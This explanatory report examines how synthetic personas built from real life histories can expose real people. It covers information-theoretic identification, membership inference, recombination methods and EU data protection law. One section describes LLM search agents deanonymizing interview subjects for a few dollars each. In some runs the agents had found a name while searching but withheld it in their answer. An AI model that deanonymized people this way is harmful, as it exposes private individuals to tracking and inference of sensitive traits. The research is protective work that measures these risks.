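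| A program recombined several real lives | A rare event from one life survives the mixing |
| Someone lightly edited one real life | The remaining details still lead to the person |
| A user supplied their own history | The profile describes the user, and the system usually knows who that is |

The order is only approximate. A profile drawn from tables about one village could reveal more about a real person than a mixture of thousands of lives. Some profiles belong in more than one row. Degli Esposti builds synthetic Italians from official tables but takes each one's answers about attitudes and health from a single survey respondent. The life stories that Rahimzadeh and colleagues generated belong in the fourth row because each started from one Bluesky user's posts, even though the stories look invented. PsyAgent's profiles start in the first row but would move to the last if a company filled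 the fields with a customer's own details. Meng and Chen's advice about consent would matter most in that case.

### Why detail identifies people

Information theory gives a simple way to measure how much a detail narrows the search for a person. If a share *p* of the population has the detail, it carries

$$\text{bits} = -\log_2 p$$

A detail that one person in eight shares carries 3 bits of identifying information, since each bit halves the number of people who fit. The United States has roughly 267 million adults, so about 28 bits are enough to narrow them to one person. A profile with ten independent fields of 3 bits each carries 30 bits, which is more than that.

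These are averages, and luck decides whether somebody else happens to fit as well. In a population of *N* people, the chance that nobody else matches a profile of *b* bits is about

$$P(\text{unique}) \approx e^{-N/2^b}$$

For American adults, this gives 37% at 28 bits, 78% at 30 bits and 97% at 33 bits. Ten such fields would therefore single out most people but not all.

The fields in a real person's profile are seldom independent. Bookkeepers are more likely than other people to have studied accounting, so once a profile mentions the job, an accounting certificate adds less information than it would alone. If the first of ten fields carries 3 bits and each of the others adds only 2, the total is 21 bits, and about 127 American adults fit the profile. Naming a town makes the person much easier to identify. In a town with 20,000 adults, the expected number of people who fit by chance is about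 0.01, so anyone who does fit is almost certainly the right person.

Correlation between attributes makes a profile less identifying on average, but an unusual combination makes it more identifying. A bookkeeper with a doctorate in physics is rarer than you would expect from the separate numbers of bookkeepers and physicists, and so easier to find.

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye calculated in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models* (2019) that 15 demographic attributes would be enough to correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. Their method estimates how likely a match is to be the right person, even when the dataset covers only a small part of the population. This weakens the common argument that releasing a sample is safe because someone who looks unique in it may share the same attributes with someone outside it.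 PsyAgent has 23 fields, although many are vaguer than a birth date or a postcode.

Even if a profile's details fit only one person, an attacker needs a second source that connects those details to a name. A professional networking page might list the bookkeeper's certificate and employer, but probably only her relatives know how often her family moved.

More detail makes a real person easier to find, but it makes an invented person less likely to fully match anyone. An invented 30-bit profile matches only 0.25 real adults on average. The remaining danger is a partial match, as in the earlier example of a named town with only one dental clinic.

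### Finding people from text

Language-model agents that search the web have made it much cheaper to identify someone from a life story, which used to take an investigator hours. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn profiles. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. An agent then identified 226 of the users (67%), and 90% of the names it proposed were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

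These users were easier targets than most, because people who link their accounts aren't trying to hide. But the agent worked from a summary of the facts, without the users' own wording, so rewriting an interview in plain prose doesn't make it anonymous. The facts that Park and colleagues found most useful for simulating a person may also be the ones that identify them.

Interviews resemble life histories more closely than forum posts do. In December 2025, Anthropic released 1,250 partly redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 scientists' interviews to specific published works, which in some cases identified the speaker. Lermen and colleagues later identified nine of 33, though they judged the matches by hand because nobody had confirmed the speakers' identities.

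Scientists are unusually easy to trace because they publish under their own names. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, searched for all 1,250 people and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. That rate may be closer to the risk for an ordinary worker, but without confirmed identities they couldn't tell how many people the search had missed.

Wen and Li built a test in which the real person behind each profile was known. They collected public facts about 822 people who had introduced themselves on a Reddit forum, had a model write a fictional interview with each, and removed names and other direct identifiers. Human judges couldn't distinguish the interviews from real ones. The five best of 15 model configurations still named the right person 47 to 48% of the time.

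This is the clearest demonstration that synthetic text can expose a real person. A model wrote every sentence of the interviews, but based them on true facts. Only about half of the collected facts appeared in the interviews, stated or hinted at, but that was often enough to identify the subject. All the subjects had web pages about them, so the success rate would be lower for people with little public presence.

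Attackers can also tell which guesses to trust. For six of the configurations with web search, 18 to 45% of all proposed names were correct, compared with 89 to 97% of the names given with high confidence. Cutting off web access doesn't remove the risk, because three open-weight models identified 15 to 28% of the subjects from memory.

The usual defences helped less than a team might hope:

- Masking the names of organisations, places and works left at least one attacker successful on 85.3% of a sample of interviews that attackers had been able to identify.
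- Replacing identifying details with plausible false ones halved the attackers' average accuracy. Several reasoning models noticed the contradictions and dismissed them as transcription errors.
- Instructing the attacking model to respect privacy reduced accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. In 37% of the answers that withheld a name, however, the model had already found it while searching.

The second result matters most for persona writers, because changing a few facts is the obvious way to disguise a real life. If the bookkeeper were real, an attacker whose method allows for some errors might still identify her after the writer changed her instrument, the illness in her family and the number of times she moved.

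A profile can also harm a real person without leading anyone to their name. Language models can use indirect clues in a person's writing to infer their location, occupation and income. Someone who already knows whose life a profile describes might use it to learn that person's religion or debts.

### Leaks from a generator trained on real lives

A team might instead train a generator on real life stories and publish only the new stories it writes. Researchers test this arrangement with a membership inference attack, an attempt to work out whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If all the stories came from people in debt counselling, knowing that someone's story was among them reveals that they had debts.

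In *The Canary's Echo*, Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025) trained a model on film reviews or news articles, had it write synthetic ones, and tested whether an attacker who saw only the synthetic text could tell which records were in the training data. The attack scored 0.71 for reviews and 0.66 for news. The score is the probability that the attacker ranks a record from the training data above one that wasn't in it, so guessing scores 0.5. The researchers wrote the test records specially and inserted each one several times, which makes a leak easier to detect than it would be for an ordinary record.

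They also found that the strangest records left fewer traces in the synthetic text, even though the model had memorised them well. An attacker with access to the model could detect such records more easily. Publishing generated profiles is therefore safer than publishing the trained generator, particularly when some of the source lives are unusual.

A match between a synthetic text and a real record may also be a coincidence. Amin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Phantoms and Disclosures*, developed a test that separates coincidences from leaks. They split the real records at random into two halves, generated text from one half, and searched that text for details that only one person in the whole dataset had, such as a phone number. Details from the other half can't have leaked into the text, so any match with them is a coincidence, which the researchers call a phantom disclosure.

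| How the synthetic text was made | Dataset | Matches with source half | Matches with held-out half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on the records | Finance | 492 | 271 |
| Model told to rewrite each record without personal details | Postings | 116 | 5 |
| Model trained with differential privacy | Finance | 15 | 11 |

In the first row, the 271 held-out matches are coincidences. Because the halves are about the same size, roughly 271 of the 492 source matches are probably coincidences too, which leaves about 221 leaks. Counting all 763 matches as leaks would overstate the number more than threefold.

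The second row is more worrying for anyone who plans to disguise interviews by having a model rewrite them. The model had instructions to leave out personal information and avoid copying sentences, but almost all the matches came from the records it was rewriting. In some other datasets, rewriting removed personal details more successfully but often kept the records' meaning. For rewritten comments from *New York Times* readers, an attack that compared meanings scored 0.93 at telling which comments had been rewritten.

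Differential privacy, the method in the last row, adds random noise during training to limit how much any one person's record can influence the result. A parameter called epsilon (ε) sets the limit. Adding or removing one record can change the probability of any output by a factor of at most about *e*^ε. The test used an epsilon of 10, which allows a factor of about 22,000, so the formal guarantee is very weak. Even so, matches with the source half were no more common than chance would explain. Amin and colleagues caution that a test like this can prove a leak but not rule one out.

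A team with a few hundred interviews could run the same check without special access to the generator. It would hold back half the interviews, generate profiles from the rest, and compare how often rare details from each half appear in the profiles.

### Screening for accidental resemblance

A coincidental match can harm a real person even if no data leaked. If a profile contains a working phone number, the number's owner may get calls whether the generator copied it or made it up.

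In *ProfileFoundry*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) generated 100,000 fictional adults with households, employers and dated life events, and took several precautions against exposing real people. They put every email address on a domain that internet standards reserve for examples, so no address can belong to anyone. They also checked each profile's name, together with its birth year or birth city, against about 684,000 notable people in Wikidata, a public database. This flagged 342 profiles. The filter was designed to flag one profile in 10,000 by mistake, which would explain only 10 or 20 of those, so most probably do match a notable person's details by coincidence. A check within the collection found seven cases in which fictional people shared a name and date of birth.

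These screens protect famous people much better than ordinary ones. Selvam and Ghosh did not check whether profiles resembled people who aren't notable, because no suitable register exists and building one would create privacy risks. They say their precautions are not a formal privacy guarantee, and warn against using the invented phone numbers, addresses and identity numbers to contact or authenticate anyone.

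When a life-history profile has no name or birth date to look up, the most useful check is for details that point to a specific place. A team can search the web for each combination of employer, town and event, and replace named schools and workplaces with general descriptions such as "a dental clinic", which could be any of thousands. If a task needs a location, a large region is usually enough.

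### Recombining real lives

*Synonymix* (2026) tries to keep the richness of real life stories without keeping any one person's story. A model first breaks each life into a graph of linked points. Some points represent people, places and institutions, others represent events, and the rest represent values or motives that an event suggests. The program then generalizes the events. For example, "Graduated from Harvard University" becomes "Graduated from University", linked to a separate point for Harvard.

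Next, the program merges points that mean the same thing, so the fathers in thirty stories become one shared point. To create a new person, it follows random links through the combined graph while staying close to a chosen theme, such as financial insecurity that drives someone to study. A model then writes a new life story from the points along the route.

The experiment combined 30 lives into synthetic profiles. To measure privacy, the researchers calculated how much of each profile came from its largest contributor. This share averaged 12.9% and ranged from 9.1% to 19.5%, well below their limit of 50%. On average, each profile drew on 29.4 of the 30 sources.

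The measure shows that the new stories aren't copies, but it doesn't show that they are anonymous. A single event, such as being the only survivor of a well-known accident, can identify someone even if it makes up 1% of a story. Several ordinary details may also be enough. If a story had 100 points and 13 came from one woman, each carrying three independent bits, those 13 would carry 39 bits, more than enough to single her out. The real protection that mixing provides is that an attacker would still have to work out which 13 belonged together. Nobody has measured how strong that protection is, because the experiment didn't include an attack.

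No real person was at risk in the experiment, since a model wrote all 30 source lives from survey respondents' demographic answers. The researchers chose invented lives because they thought it unethical to put real people's detailed histories through an untested system. They left a systematic test of differential privacy for later work, as 30 lives are too few for it to work well.

Recombination can also make profiles less realistic. The researchers mention that it could produce a chronically ill 90-year-old who enjoys tennis. On 65% of questions with ordered answers, recombination changed the simulated answers less than adding a life story to demographic facts had. This was true of only 49% of the other questions.

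### Restricting access to real interviews

If real histories are hard to disguise, the alternative is to control who can use them. Park and colleagues, whose two-hour interviews made simulated answers much more accurate, replaced participants' names with pseudonyms but told participants that "achieving complete anonymity remains challenging" and that future models might infer more from the data than current ones can. Participants can withdraw at any time, and for 25 years after the study the researchers will honour requests to delete data.

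In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues announced a plan for two levels of access. Academic researchers who signed an agreement could get combined results for groups of simulated people on a fixed set of questions. Those who wanted to ask individual simulations their own questions would first have to explain their purpose and the possible harms. In both cases, the interviews would stay on Stanford's server, and the university would log how people used the system.

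Even if the transcripts stay on a server, a simulation might reveal parts of an interview because its prompt contains the whole text. Park and colleagues recognised that someone could identify a participant by asking probing questions. They also worried that a user might manipulate a simulation into saying something offensive and attribute it to the real person. Giving users only combined results reduces both risks, but these are much less useful to a researcher who wants simulated individuals to interact.

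Park and colleagues have published their code and overall results, but not the interviews or the simulations built from them. Academic researchers can apply for participants' de-identified survey answers, their demographic data and the simulations' answers to the same surveys. The terms of consent rule out commercial use, so a company that wants interview-based personas would have to conduct its own interviews.

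### European data protection law

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to personal data, which Article 4 defines as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. The regulation has no separate category for synthetic data. Under Recital 26, a person is identifiable if anyone could identify them by means "reasonably likely to be used", considering the cost, time and available technology. The recital gives singling someone out as an example of such means.

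The regulation therefore doesn't cover an invented life that relates to no real person, but it probably covers a rewritten interview if an agent can trace the speaker for a few dollars. As such attacks become cheaper, text that once counted as anonymous may no longer qualify. Putting real interviews into a generator uses personal data and needs a legal basis, even if the finished profiles are anonymous.

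Accidental matches are less clear. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. If readers think a profile describes the only bookkeeper at a real clinic, it might relate to her through its effect, even if its author never knew she existed.

Pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names and someone keeps the key separately, remain personal for whoever can use the key but may not be personal for everyone else. In September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on a case in which the Single Resolution Board, an EU banking authority, had passed coded comments from shareholders and creditors to the consultancy Deloitte. It held that whether such data are personal for a recipient depends on whether that recipient could reasonably identify the people. The board still had to tell people in advance that it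 would share their comments, because it could identify them. A university that shares coded life stories with a company would be in a similar position, and if the company had an agent with web search, it would struggle to argue that it couldn't identify anyone.

Article 9 of the GDPR gives extra protection to data that reveal certain sensitive attributes, including ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health and sexual orientation. This includes data that reveal an attribute indirectly. In a 2022 case about published declarations of interests in Lithuania, the Court of Justice ruled that naming someone's partner can reveal their sexual orientation and so falls under Article 9. In a 2023 case about Meta, it added that the protection applies whether or not the revealed information is correct.

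Removing demographic labels from a real user's profile therefore doesn't necessarily avoid Article 9. If the bookkeeper were a real customer, her membership in a church choir might count as data revealing her religion, and a system that inferred her ethnicity from her two languages could be processing sensitive data even if the inference was wrong. None of this applies to an invented person, which is a legal advantage of synthetic profiles.

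The EU may narrow its definition of personal data. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed to amend the GDPR so that information would not be personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation can. The EU's data protection authorities urged legislators in February 2026 to reject this change. The proposal has no legal force unless the European Parliament and the Council adopt it, so a team should check the regulation's current text before relying on the narrower definition.

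### Why protecting people makes profiles more typical

The details that identify people are often the ones that make a profile useful. A fact true of one person in 1,000 provides about 10 bits of identifying information, and it also distinguishes a persona from the average member of its group. Removing such facts protects people but makes the profiles more alike.

The differentially private version of *Synonymix* would work this way, by dropping points that too few source lives share. Suppose a team applies a simpler rule and keeps only details that at least five interviewees mention. If 2% of people send money to relatives abroad, about four of 200 interviewees will mention it, so the rule will delete it from every profile and the budgeting team will never see the problem. With 2,000 interviews, about 40 people would mention the payments, and the rule would keep the detail.

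Such a rule affects small groups most. Experiences that are common within a minority can still be rare in the whole pool, so a privacy filter may leave the profiles of minority members with only the details they share with everyone else. This form of flattening occurs before the answering model receives the profiles.

A larger pool reduces the conflict but costs more. A team can also change only the details that don't matter for its task. For the budgeting app, it matters that the bookkeeper lost working hours to care for a relative, but the relative could be an aunt, and the illness doesn't have to be a stroke. These changes reduce the risk but don't remove it, as the attacks on falsified interviews showed.

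Invented lives avoid much of this conflict. Selvam and Ghosh deliberately kept some rare combinations in their collection, such as people with doctorates in jobs that don't need one. They could do so because they weren't using anyone's private history. A team that learns from published research that some well-paid migrants support their parents can invent an engineer who does. But it can't invent a problem nobody on the team has heard of, which is a good reason to interview real people as well. The team could keep those transcripts private, list the kinds of problem that several people described, and write new characters who have them.
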